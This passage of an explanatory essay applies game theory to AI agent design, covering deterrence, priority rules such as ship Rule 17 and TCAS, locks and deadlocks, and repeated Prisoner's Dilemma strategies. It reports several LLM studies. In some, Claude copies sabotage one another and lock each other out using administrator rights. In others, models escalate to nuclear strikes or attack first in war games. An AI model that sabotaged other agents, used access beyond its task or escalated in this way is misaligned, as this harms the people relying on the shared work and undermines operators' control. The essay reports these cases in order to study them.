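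In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) studied a simpler repeated game. In each round, two agents each choose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. For each agent, the outcomes from best to worst are attacking a peaceful counterpart, mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. Four models played 20 games each under four sets of conditions.

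| Conditions | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents | 81% |
| Two agents who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents who can send messages | 42.5% |

Of the 52 attacks in the basic version, 51 came in the first round, before either agent had seen the other do anything. The agents attacked because the other might attack, or because attacking a peaceful agent gave the highest payoff. GPT-5 reasoned that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Jervis describes a similar danger in the last stages of a crisis, when leaders who think war is inevitable may see striking first as the only way to limit the damage.

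When agents could send each other messages, first-round attacks fell from 51 to 33 out of 80 games. Messages could be read only from the following round, so nothing the agents said can have caused this drop. Knowing that they would be able to talk seems to have been enough to make some of them wait. In games that continued, agents used the messages to build trust. One proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it a round in advance.

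The rules again favoured aggression, because an attack ended the game before the victim could retaliate. The game is useful for studying fear of a first strike, but not for testing whether the prospect of retaliation would have prevented an attack.

### When firmness works

Deterrence depends on what the counterpart sees as a punishment, as Jervis shows in *Deterrence and Perception*. Theodore Roosevelt warned that he would send troops to Cuba if the country's warring factions raided American property. Both factions thought American intervention would help them, so they began raiding American property.

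The counterpart must also expect better treatment if it complies. Let g be its gain from a hostile step and P the cost of the punishment. Let q be the chance of punishment if it takes the step, and s the chance if it doesn't. The threat works when

(q − s)P > g

Suppose g is 1, P is 5 and q is 60%. If the counterpart is sure that holding back will keep it safe, s is zero and the threat is worth 3, easily enough to deter it. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent will punish it anyway, the threat is worth only 0.5. The agent is just as likely to carry out its threat as before, but the counterpart now has little reason to comply, which is why a threat has to be clearly conditional.

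The threat should also be limited. Few would expect the agent to do something drastic, and if the counterpart sees only a 0.1% chance of a punishment of 500, the expected punishment is also just 0.5. Preparing to carry out a huge threat may also look like preparing an attack. In the shared folder, the first agent could say, "If you overwrite my files again, I will restore them and tell the administrator." This threat is easy to believe because the agent loses little by carrying it out. Doing so causes no lasting damage, and the threat lapses if the other agent stops.

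In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 never made a convincing threat. It announced restraint and then showed it, and it lost all four games against the other models, which learned that they could escalate safely. When it played a copy of itself, neither side in 40 turns went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Two copies of Claude, by contrast, found each other's threats credible, and both kept escalating until one won after seven turns.

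Early concessions can also make later firmness more dangerous. GPT-5.2 behaved quite differently in games with a deadline and won six of eight, though the scenarios in those games also differed in other ways. In one game, Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as bluffs. Just after that, GPT-5.2 chose one of the most extreme actions available, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. An agent that gives way until it reaches an undisclosed limit makes this kind of mistake more likely. An agent with a limit should usually say so early, while the counterpart can still back down without losing much.

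It is less clear how much an agent should give up to protect a reputation for firmness. Jervis thought it plausible that a state known for standing firm could let some disputes pass without harming its image, but he found no solid evidence for this. He also noted that scholars knew little about how such reputations form or how quickly they fade. A designer should therefore be wary of arguments that an agent must win a minor dispute for the sake of its reputation. The argument is stronger in bargaining, because a counterpart that has gained from one unjustified demand has an obvious reason to make another.

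### Limits to build into an agent

Before replying to a step that looks hostile, the agent should look for an innocent explanation. It can check whether its own last action provoked the step, whether the counterpart has conflicting instructions, and whether a fault caused it. It should then ask the counterpart, or whoever is responsible for both agents. The copies in Anthropic's experiment could have saved hours by doing this first. The agent should also admit its own accidents promptly and undo them where it can.

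If the agent still can't tell whether the counterpart is afraid or looking for weakness, it can make a small, reversible concession. A frightened counterpart will probably relax, while one looking for weakness will ask for more.

When the agent does reply to a hostile step, its reply should be smaller than that step and never exceed a fixed cap. But a counterpart that knows about the cap may exploit it. If it gains 1 by taking 1 from the agent and loses only 0.8 to the reply, it gains 0.2 each time. Capped replies still deter sabotage that hurts the victim more than it helps the saboteur. If destroying work worth 1 gains the saboteur only 0.5, a reply that is certain to take away 0.8 is enough. In a dispute over price, one side's loss is the other's gain, so the agent needs a different deterrent, such as refusing to deal. Forgiving strategies in repeated games, which sometimes let a hostile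 step pass, involve much the same trade-off between avoiding escalation and deterring exploitation.

The agent should delay any step it can't undo. Waiting is easier for an agent that can survive being wrong. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor made its intentions clear, but Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and would already have been in grave danger by then.

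A designer can give an agent some of Britain's security by keeping backup copies of its work. In Skyrms's Stag Hunt, a backup that raised the payoff for misplaced trust from 0 to 2 would lower the probability of cooperation needed to justify trust from 75% to 50%. Backups also don't threaten anyone, which matters because Jervis warns that a state that is both invulnerable and able to attack makes its neighbours more afraid.

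An agent should not delay if the counterpart could do irreversible damage in the meantime. An agent that sees someone deleting a customer database should act at once, but it can suspend the other account instead of destroying it. Some of the Mythos truces were possible only because the winning copy could reverse the lockout.

These limits shouldn't depend on the model's own restraint, which GPT-5.2 largely lost in the games with deadlines. The copies in Anthropic's experiment could lock one another out because they had administrator rights on the shared computer. An agent that only has to rewrite one program rarely needs the power to remove other users, and without that power it can't lock them out, however suspicious it becomes.

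## Priority rules that settle who yields

Two strangers in a game of Chicken struggle to settle who yields because each has as much reason as the other to go first. A shared rule can break the tie if it is based on something both can see. At a four-way stop, for example, drivers go in the order they arrived, so nobody has to guess how bold or patient the others are.

### A traffic light in the game of Chicken

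Suppose we add a traffic light to the Chicken table, where each side gets −10 from a clash. The light shows green to one side, chosen at random with equal chances, and red to the other. An agent that sees red expects the counterpart to hold firm, so it gets −1 by yielding and −10 by holding firm. An agent that sees green expects the counterpart to yield, so it gets 1 by holding firm and 0 by yielding. Each side does best by obeying the light as long as the other obeys it too.

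Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, an idea Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Each player sees a signal and has a planned action for each possible signal, and no player can gain by changing plans while the others keep to theirs.

With the light, each side gets 1 in half of the meetings and −1 in the other half, for an average of 0, and they never crash. Without it, in the equilibrium where both choose at random, each holds firm 10% of the time and gets −0.1 on average, and they crash in 1% of meetings.

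The difference looks small only because the table counts no loss when both sides yield. Two drivers who both stop to let each other through lose time. If each loses 1 this way, then in the random equilibrium each holds firm in two meetings out of 11, both wait in two-thirds of meetings, and the average payoff drops to −1. The light still gives an average of 0 because it never stops both drivers at once.

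A rule like this can be stable without being fair. A side that always got the red light would lose 1 at every meeting, but it would still do better by stopping than by crashing.

The break-even probability still matters at a green light. Here p is the chance that the other driver runs the red, and a crash would be so bad that a careful driver still looks both ways.

### Owners and intruders

The biologist John Maynard Smith studied how animals could settle contests without an outside signal telling them who should yield. In one strategy, "owner keeps, intruder leaves," an animal fights for a territory it already holds and gives up one it has just entered. We can test whether this strategy would last by using the Chicken payoffs to work out how an animal with a different strategy would do among animals that all follow this one, if each is the owner half the time.

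| Newcomer's strategy | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Always hold firm | 1 | −10 | −4.5 |
| Always yield | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

Neither of the other strategies does as well, so neither can spread. Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy that resists others in this way evolutionarily stable.

The opposite rule, "intruder takes, owner leaves", passes the same test. A rule only has to use a fact that both sides read the same way, and need not favour whoever needs the territory more. A designer should therefore usually adopt the convention that counterparts already follow, even if another would be more sensible.

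A priority rule also works better if neither side can easily change the fact it depends on. If priority goes to whoever arrives first, drivers have a reason to speed up as they approach.

### Hold on, may act, must act

Ships have a more careful version of a priority rule. When two power-driven ships are crossing and might collide, the one that has the other on its starboard (right) side must keep out of the way. It is the give-way vessel, and the other is the stand-on vessel. Rule 17 of the international collision regulations sets out what the stand-on vessel must do. The US version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Action by stand-on vessel (Rule 17)*, has three stages:

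- The stand-on vessel must keep its course and speed.
- It may turn or slow down as soon as it becomes apparent that the other vessel is not taking appropriate action.
- It must act once it is so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone.

In this example, two cargo ships are approaching at right angles, each travelling at 12 knots (0.2 nautical miles a minute) and four nautical miles from the point where their paths cross. The rule gives no distances, so we assume that the give-way ship needs three minutes to get clear and that a prudent captain would turn it at least ten minutes before it reaches the crossing point.

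| Time to crossing point | Distance between ships | Give-way ship | Stand-on ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5.7 miles | Should turn early and clearly | Must keep course and speed |
| 10 minutes | 2.8 miles | Has not turned | May act |
| 3 minutes | 0.8 miles | Can no longer avoid a collision alone | Must act |

A stand-on ship 20 minutes from a possible collision doesn't have to turn away at once, even though a collision would be so harmful that the break-even calculation seems to favor it. The ship can hold its course and still turn later, when it will know more. Suppose 2% of give-way ships never turn, and 90% of the rest have turned by the time ten minutes remain. A ship that hasn't turned by then has a 17% chance of never turning. If 99% of the rest have turned by the time six minutes remain, the chance for a ship still on its old course is 67%.

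Holding course early also helps the give-way ship, which can plan its turn around a ship that moves predictably. If both turned, they might turn into each other. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a stand-on ship that acts in the second stage must, if it can, avoid turning to port for a vessel on its port side, because that vessel may at last be turning to starboard, into the same water.

An earlier version of the rule had no second stage. A critique published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1965) called the stand-on ship's position "a rather dubious privilege" because the ship had to steam into danger until a collision was imminent, and courts enforced that duty. A ship that needed five minutes to get clear would have been in serious trouble if it waited until three minutes before the crossing point.

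A give-way captain could try to exploit the last two stages by carrying on until the other ship turned away. Rule 17 discourages this by requiring the give-way ship to keep out of the way throughout, so a captain who forced the other ship to turn would still be in breach.

### Autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, adopted its first safety code for autonomous cargo ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The MASS Code leaves the collision rules as they are. Autonomous ships should follow them like any other ship and have no privilege over conventional ones. A human captain therefore doesn't need to know whether the ship ahead has a crew.

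This also rules out the simplest cautious default, which is to turn away from every other ship. An autonomous ship that did so would break the first stage of Rule 17 whenever it was the stand-on vessel, and it might turn into the path of a ship that was already giving way.

Under the code, decisions to change course or speed should be timely and shouldn't create another intolerable risk. The code doesn't specify how software should decide that the other ship is failing to give way, so designers have to set that threshold. A human master remains responsible for the ship in every mode, and people who can control its navigation must have a simple way to override the system immediately.

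The code is voluntary for now. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

### Opposite instructions for two aircraft

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which determines in flight which aircraft should climb and which should descend. The computer in each aircraft tracks the other aircraft and predicts their closest approach. It chooses the direction, up or down, that leaves more height between them, and where it can, it avoids a path through the other's altitude. It then instructs its own crew to climb or descend and sends the other computer a message ruling out the same direction.

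Usually one computer detects the threat slightly earlier and chooses a direction, and the other takes the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft whose transponder has the higher identification number reverses its choice. Both computers can read this number and it always breaks the tie, although it is unrelated to which aircraft is better placed to climb.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 passenger jet were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling both, along with a third aircraft on another frequency. The table follows the timeline in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

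| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeated the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent", which the controller did not take in |
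| 8 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended at almost the same rate and collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

Either TCAS or the controller could have prevented the collision. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. The BFU also found that the controller's instruction, though late, would have been enough if TCAS hadn't sent the Boeing down as well. The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, who had picked a different aircraft to descend.

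The Tupolev's crew had some reason to follow the controller over TCAS. Their flight manual described obeying controllers as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision and TCAS as an additional tool. However, another passage prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. BFU found the international and national rules incomplete and partly contradictory. It concluded that pilots must follow TCAS at this stage because they have no better basis for a decision.

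That ranking makes sense because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft, while the controller had no automatic way of seeing TCAS's instructions. A designer who gives an agent two sources of orders should likewise decide which one takes priority, and make sure the counterpart's designer has chosen the same one. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes an almost identical conflict between instructions 17 months before Überlingen. In January 2001, it brought two airliners carrying 677 people within 35 feet of each other over Japan.

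TCAS was also slow to detect that one crew was disobeying. It could reverse its instructions, but only after the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two descended together, less than 100 feet apart for much of the way, so TCAS never reversed them. A later version of the software detects this kind of vertical chase.

### When a priority rule fails

Some counterparts don't know the rule. A small child doesn't know what a red light means, and a driver may come from a country with a different rule for unmarked junctions. The agent with priority should then act in stages, as ships do at sea, and hold its course only while it can still stop.

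In other cases, both sides believe they have priority. Suppose each side misreads who has priority 5% of the time, independently of the other. When an agent thinks it has priority, there is a 9.5% chance that the counterpart thinks the same. That is just low enough to justify going ahead if a clash means a loss of 10. If the loss is 10,000, going ahead is justified only if each side is wrong no more than about once in 20,000 encounters.

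Even experts can disagree about whether a rule applies. In a UK Supreme Court case about a collision at sea, the judges Briggs and Hamblen had to settle two questions about when the crossing rules apply, although those rules date from 1972. Crews must act before a court can rule, so if the crew of a stand-on ship is in doubt, it should watch for a clear turn by the other vessel and not rely on its own reading of the rules.

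A counterpart may also fake the fact that decides priority. Ships broadcast their positions by radio, and a false broadcast could make a ship seem to be somewhere else. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* describes a replacement system that adds authentication to reduce this risk, with rules expected to take effect in 2028. Authentication can show which ship sent a message, but not whether the position it reports is true. An agent should check the claim against something the counterpart doesn't control, such as the agent's own radar.

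Finally, someone with authority may override the rule, as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. Robotaxis have had trouble recognising such instructions. An override is safest when it changes what both sides do. A police officer at a junction stops one stream of traffic before releasing the other. At Überlingen, the controller redirected only one aircraft while TCAS was redirecting both.

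### Locks, queues and ownership records

Software agents can have priority rules that are much harder to break. A lock lets only one agent at a time change a file, so the computer enforces the rule "owner keeps, intruder leaves." A queue grants access in order of arrival, preferably by the server's clock, since an agent could backdate its own request. An ownership record shows which agent is responsible for a file and who assigned it. The copies of Claude that sabotaged one another in Anthropic's experiment had no such record.

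Locks create a new problem when an agent needs more than one. Suppose one agent has locked the price list and needs the order form, while another has locked the order form and needs the price list. Each waits for the other and neither can continue, which engineers call a deadlock.

*DPBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents that claim shared resources at the same time, describes two classical ways to prevent deadlock. All agents can take resources in the same fixed order, or one agent can take them in the reverse order from the rest. The fixed order works because each waiting agent wants a resource later in the order than any it already holds. Agents therefore cannot form a circle in which each waits for a resource the next one holds, because the resources would have to get later at every step and still return to the first.

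In DPBench, success depended on group size, the coordination strategy in the prompt, and whether the agents could exchange messages before committing. Without several rounds of messages, remembering earlier rounds had no detectable effect. A designer therefore shouldn't expect agents to work out a convention just by meeting repeatedly.

Another approach is to let deadlocks happen and then break them. *SyncPlan* (2026) gives each agent explicit steps such as "wait until your teammate arrives". The software keeps a map with an arrow from each waiting agent to the one it is waiting for. If the arrows form a loop, a coordinator makes a new plan. This requires somebody who can see what every agent is waiting for, which competing companies might not allow.

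Agents that always back off can get stuck too. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes two robots that keep moving out of each other's way without either finishing its task. A fixed tie-breaker like the one in TCAS would let one of them through.

A lock also needs a time limit, in case its holder crashes. Suppose an agent's lock expires after 60 seconds, but the agent was only paused and tries to save its work after 70. By then another agent may hold the lock. The server can block the late save by numbering each lock it grants and rejecting work that carries an older number. The second agent can then go ahead without finding out whether the first has crashed, is slow or is uncooperative.

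Sometimes the designer can remove the contest. *TraceFix* (2026), which uses an automatic checker to find and repair faults in agents' coordination rules, notes that coding agents can each work on a separate copy of the files. Somebody still has to merge the results, but no agent can block another in the meantime. Agents can't copy a laboratory instrument or a factory machine, so they need locks to share one.

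Language models are a poor place to keep the rule. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that their outputs vary at random and that the meaning of their messages can drift over several exchanges, even when no single message contains an obvious error. An agent told in its prompt to respect other agents' files may therefore do so only most of the time, while a lock outside the model works every time, provided the agent cannot remove it.

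Priority rules can help only once agents from different companies agree on a protocol. If one company's system gives priority to the earliest request and another's to the largest order, both agents may claim the last 500 chairs. The seller can settle that by keeping one queue for everyone. Price is harder to settle, because no visible fact determines which side should get the gap between $75 and $95. The agents could agree to split the difference at $85, but a buyer that opened at $65 would pay only $80, so both sides would have a reason to open with more extreme figures.

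## Adjusting to what the counterpart does

When two agents deal with each other repeatedly, each can base its next move on what the other did last time, without guessing what the other intends. Suppose the buying agent orders chairs from the same seller every month. The seller can send sound chairs or shoddy ones, and the buyer can pay in full or find a pretext to withhold some of the money. Either side gains by cheating in any given month, but both do badly if both cheat.

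This is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The usual payoffs for each round are:

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating corresponds to yielding, and defecting to holding firm. Defecting always scores higher in a single round, but over many rounds two players who cooperate each get 3 per round, while two who defect each get only 1.

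Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the counterpart's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, Axelrod found that successful strategies never defect first, retaliate when the other side defects, forgive it once it cooperates again, and are easy to understand. Being easy to understand makes tit-for-tat work as a commitment, because a counterpart that understands it does best by cooperating, as long as the two are likely to meet again. But tit-for-tat isn't the best strategy in every setting. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all settings.

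### Mistakes and forgiveness

Two tit-for-tat players get 3 each until one of them makes a mistake. Suppose a bank error delays the buyer's payment and the seller takes this for cheating. The next month, the seller sends shoddy chairs, while the buyer pays in full because last month's delivery was sound. From then on they take turns cheating each other, and each averages 2.5.

Only another mistake can break this pattern. Half the time it restores cooperation, and half the time it starts a run of mutual defection, which lasts until there is yet another mistake. In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its rounds cooperating, half taking turns and a quarter defecting, so each player averages

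¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

Making mistakes rarer postpones the first quarrel but doesn't raise this long-run average, because each quarrel then takes longer to end.

Generous tit-for-tat responds to a defection by cooperating anyway with some probability g. To find out how large g can safely be, consider a counterpart that defects once and then goes back to cooperating. It gains 2 in the first round (5 instead of 3). In the next round the agent retaliates with probability 1 − g, which costs the counterpart 3 (0 instead of 3). The defection doesn't pay if

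3(1 − g) ≥ 2

g ≤ 1/3

If the agent forgives a defection with probability g, a counterpart that always defects gets 5 when the agent forgives and 1 when it doesn't, an average of 1 + 4g. That is less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation as long as g is below 1/2, so 1/3 is the tighter limit.

The next table shows the benefits and drawbacks of forgiveness. The second column is for players that each make a mistake in 1% of their moves. The last two columns are for players that make no mistakes, and they leave out the first round.

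| Chance of forgiving | Average against its own kind | Average against a constant defector | The defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 2.91 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 1/3 | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 1/2 | 2.98 | 0.50 | 3.00 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 10%. Going from 10% to 1/3 gains the agent another 0.06 a round against agents that use the same strategy, but loses 0.23 a round against a constant defector. The increase is therefore worthwhile only if fewer than about one in five counterparts are constant defectors. A designer should treat 1/3 as a ceiling.

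The ceiling is lower if the relationship may end. If the probability of another round is w, the ceiling is 1 − 2/(3w), which is about 26% when w is 90% and 11% when w is 75%. When w is below two-thirds, even strict tit-for-tat can't deter an occasional defection. When w is below one-half, no threat to stop cooperating can deter defection.

Tit-for-tat also fails to recover from mistakes when players move in turn, as negotiators do. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) describes a strategy for such games that recovers from an accidental defection in three rounds.

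### The opening move

In the first round there is nothing to copy. An agent that opens by cooperating loses 1 if the counterpart turns out to be a constant defector. An agent that opens by defecting and then copies starts a quarrel with any tit-for-tat player it meets, which costs it half a point a round. Over ten rounds that comes to 5, so cooperating first is better if there is more than a one in six chance that the counterpart plays tit-for-tat. Over two rounds the chance has to be more than one in two. (This leaves out counterparts that never retaliate, from whom a hostile opening gains 2.)

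In other games, the best opening depends on the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play companies racing to develop AI. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won a large prize but could then lose everything. That risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

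Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled which strategies would spread if players copied successful ones. When the maximum risk of losing everything is 10%, playing Unsafe every time does best. At 60%, the favoured strategy is to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it is to open with Safe and then copy the rival. Opening with Unsafe makes sense at 60% because one Unsafe round out of nine is enough to beat a rival that always plays Safe, and it adds only a 6.7% risk of losing everything.

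People didn't follow this pattern closely. They played Unsafe about as often at 60% as at 90%, although the researchers had predicted a difference. In a later exploratory analysis, people were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so, and less likely when they were ahead. Those who opened with Unsafe also tended to play it more in later rounds.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with language models. In the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54% and three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. Pham and colleagues then sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fitted just three. GPT-5.4-nano nearly matched the human average, but about half of its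 games fitted none of the patterns. A model's average is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat a particular rival. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but for two of the Gemini models the level of risk mattered most.

Some models may not follow the game well enough to have a strategy. When Pham and colleagues quizzed Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. A designer who wants an agent to play tit-for-tat would do better to write the strategy in ordinary code than to describe it in a prompt.

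### Language models in tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used here. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions and gave a reason for each. In most of the tournaments, two models played against ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat. Each competitor started with two of the 24 places. After each of the first four phases, competitors that had scored well gained places and those that had scored badly lost them.

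With a 10% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o-mini cooperated 88% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 85%. Neither lost places, and GPT-4o-mini went from two to three. With a 75% chance of ending, another round was far too unlikely for the threat of retaliation to sustain cooperation. Gemini cut its cooperation to 2%, while GPT-4o-mini raised its own to 96% and had no places left by the third phase. Gemini finished with 16 places, and a version of tit-for-tat that opens by defecting held the other eight.

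These models were small and are now well out of date, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. The scores were also closer than the collapse suggests. The two models averaged 2.21 and 2.17 points a move, but the rule for awarding places magnified small leads. Still, GPT-4o-mini's habit of cooperating helped it among reciprocators and became a serious weakness once most of the field defected.

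Newer models have a similar weakness. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units towards a shared target of 120. If the group misses the target, there is a known risk that everyone loses what they have kept. Four of the five models tested each contributed about a sixth of the target, whether the risk was 10% or 100%. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could achieve nothing.

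Huynh and colleagues then placed each model with five scripted partners. The models played only 186 of 1,000 such games exactly right, and in all 186 the right answer was to contribute an equal share, which they usually did anyway. When the partners never contributed, the target was out of reach and every unit was wasted, yet the models put in between 8 and 31 units on average. Some early contributions are excusable, since a model had to find out what its partners were like. But Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each put in another 11 or 12 units after the target had become impossible to reach.

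The paper's title overstates the result a little. For four of the models, the partners' behaviour explained most of the variation in what the models paid. They responded to their partners, but not in the way that would have earned them the most. When asked separately, several correctly said which choice paid better at a given risk, but then played the same way regardless. So a designer can't rely on an agent's answers to predict whether it will adapt.

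### Extortion and generosity

An agent that adapts also gives its counterpart a way to steer it. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that force the other player to accept an unfair share. One of them cooperates with a probability that depends on the previous round:

| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
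|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Against a victim that always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 64% of rounds and averages 3.73, while the victim averages 1.91. Mutual defection would give each of them 1, so the extortioner gains 2.73 over that and the victim 0.91, a ratio of three to one. In the long run this ratio stays the same whatever the victim does, so the victim can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. Its best response is to cooperate every time. In Press and Dyson's simulations, a player that made small changes to improve its own score always ended up cooperating every time. An agent trained only to maximise its own score could easily learn to do the same.

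An agent that recognises the extortion can refuse to go along with it by defecting every time. Both sides then end up with 1 a round, which lowers the agent's payoff by 0.91 and the extortioner's by 2.73. This is worth doing if the extortioner may change its policy in response. If it can't, or isn't monitoring the agent's behaviour, the agent lowers its own payoff and gains nothing.

People often refuse to cooperate with an extortionate player. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students play 60 rounds each against an extortionate or a generous program, without telling them they faced a computer. The extortionate programs beat their opponents but earned only about €0.20 a round, compared with about €0.24 for the generous ones. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortion and 68% against generosity,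 although the financial incentive to cooperate was similar. In a later experiment with longer games, where people knew they were playing a computer, extortion did better. This result is less reassuring, because people dealing with an AI agent will often know what it is.

With a generous strategy, the reverse of an extortionate one, either both players get the full reward for cooperating or the generous player gets less than its counterpart. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generous strategies replace extortionate ones in all but very small populations. Two extortioners end up defecting against each other and get 1 point each, while two generous players get 3 each. A company whose agents often meet one another has the same reason to prefer generosity, but an agent that deals mainly with a single outside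 counterpart can't count on this advantage.

### Risking only what earlier rounds have won

In their work on safe exploitation, the computer scientists Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm studied how an agent can take advantage of a weak opponent without risking a loss. They considered repeated zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

An agent that chooses rock, paper or scissors at random breaks even on average against any opponent. If the opponent seems to favour rock, the agent could switch to paper, but an opponent that was only pretending would then play scissors. Suppose a fourth move loses 1 point to each of the other three. An opponent that plays it against the random agent gives away a point, and the agent can risk that point by playing paper in the next round. At worst, it ends up even. The agent can't do this with a point it won by luck, because random play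 loses such points as often as it wins them.

The Prisoner's Dilemma isn't zero-sum, but an agent can keep a similar account. By always defecting, it would be sure of at least 1 point a round. After five rounds of mutual cooperation it has earned 15 points, 10 more than the 5 it could have guaranteed. Each time the counterpart betrays it, it gets 0 instead of 1, so it could suffer ten betrayals and still be no worse off than if it had always taken the guaranteed minimum. The account sets a limit on losses, but the agent should still retaliate, because a counterpart that knew it would tolerate ten betrayals would collect 5 points for each.

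### Strangers, new names and large orders

These strategies don't help the car with a pedestrian it will never see again. In a one-off meeting, the agent has no previous move to copy and no later round in which to retaliate, so it has to go back to the break-even calculation.

A fleet can turn repeated meetings into one-off ones by accident. If robotaxis don't share records, the fifty-first car to meet a pedestrian who has stepped in front of fifty others will respond as if it were the first. The fleet then always uses its opening move and never adjusts to that person's behavior. Sharing records would fix this, but it would mean tracking pedestrians across a city. Sharing records about companies raises fewer objections.

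A seller that cheats every buyer once and comes back under a new name gets 5 a round, instead of 3 for dealing honestly. A deposit of more than 2, which the seller forfeits if it cheats, removes the gain and costs an honest seller little. But somebody has to hold the deposit and decide whether a bad delivery was cheating or a mistake.

Cheating is harder to prevent when a seller saves it for the largest deal. Suppose there is a 90% chance of another order after each one, so the seller can expect nine more. If cheating ends the buyer's trust for good, the seller loses 2 on each of those, or 18 in all. Cheating gains the seller 2 on an ordinary order and proportionally more on a larger one, so any order more than nine times the usual size gives even a seller with a perfect record a reason to cheat. On an order 15 times the usual size, the gain is 30, and a deposit of more than 12 from the seller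 would remove that reason. The buyer could instead take delivery in 15 instalments and pay for each as it arrives.

Starting small applies the same idea to newcomers. If the first order is a tenth of the usual size, an agent loses 90% less to a counterpart that cheats at the first chance. Starting small also discourages cheats from changing names, since one that returns as a newcomer has to give up the large orders.

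Honest newcomers bear part of this cost. With the payoffs here, the buyer gains 2 from an honest first deal and loses 1 from a dishonest one, compared with mutual distrust. Leaving aside the effect on name-changers, starting small is worthwhile only if more than two-thirds of newcomers cheat. If the buyer would lose 20 from a dishonest deal, the threshold falls to one in eleven.

A shared reputation lets an agent respond to how the counterpart has treated others, but a patient cheat can build a good one at little cost by honoring small deals. A buyer about to order 5,000 chairs should therefore give little weight to a hundred honest deliveries of ten chairs each.

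### Similarity signals

Copies of the same model that share no memory may still have a reason to cooperate, because they probably reason alike. If the counterpart is certain to do whatever the agent does, the agent is choosing between mutual cooperation, with a payoff of 3 each, and mutual defection, with a payoff of 1 each. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since neither choice causes the other.

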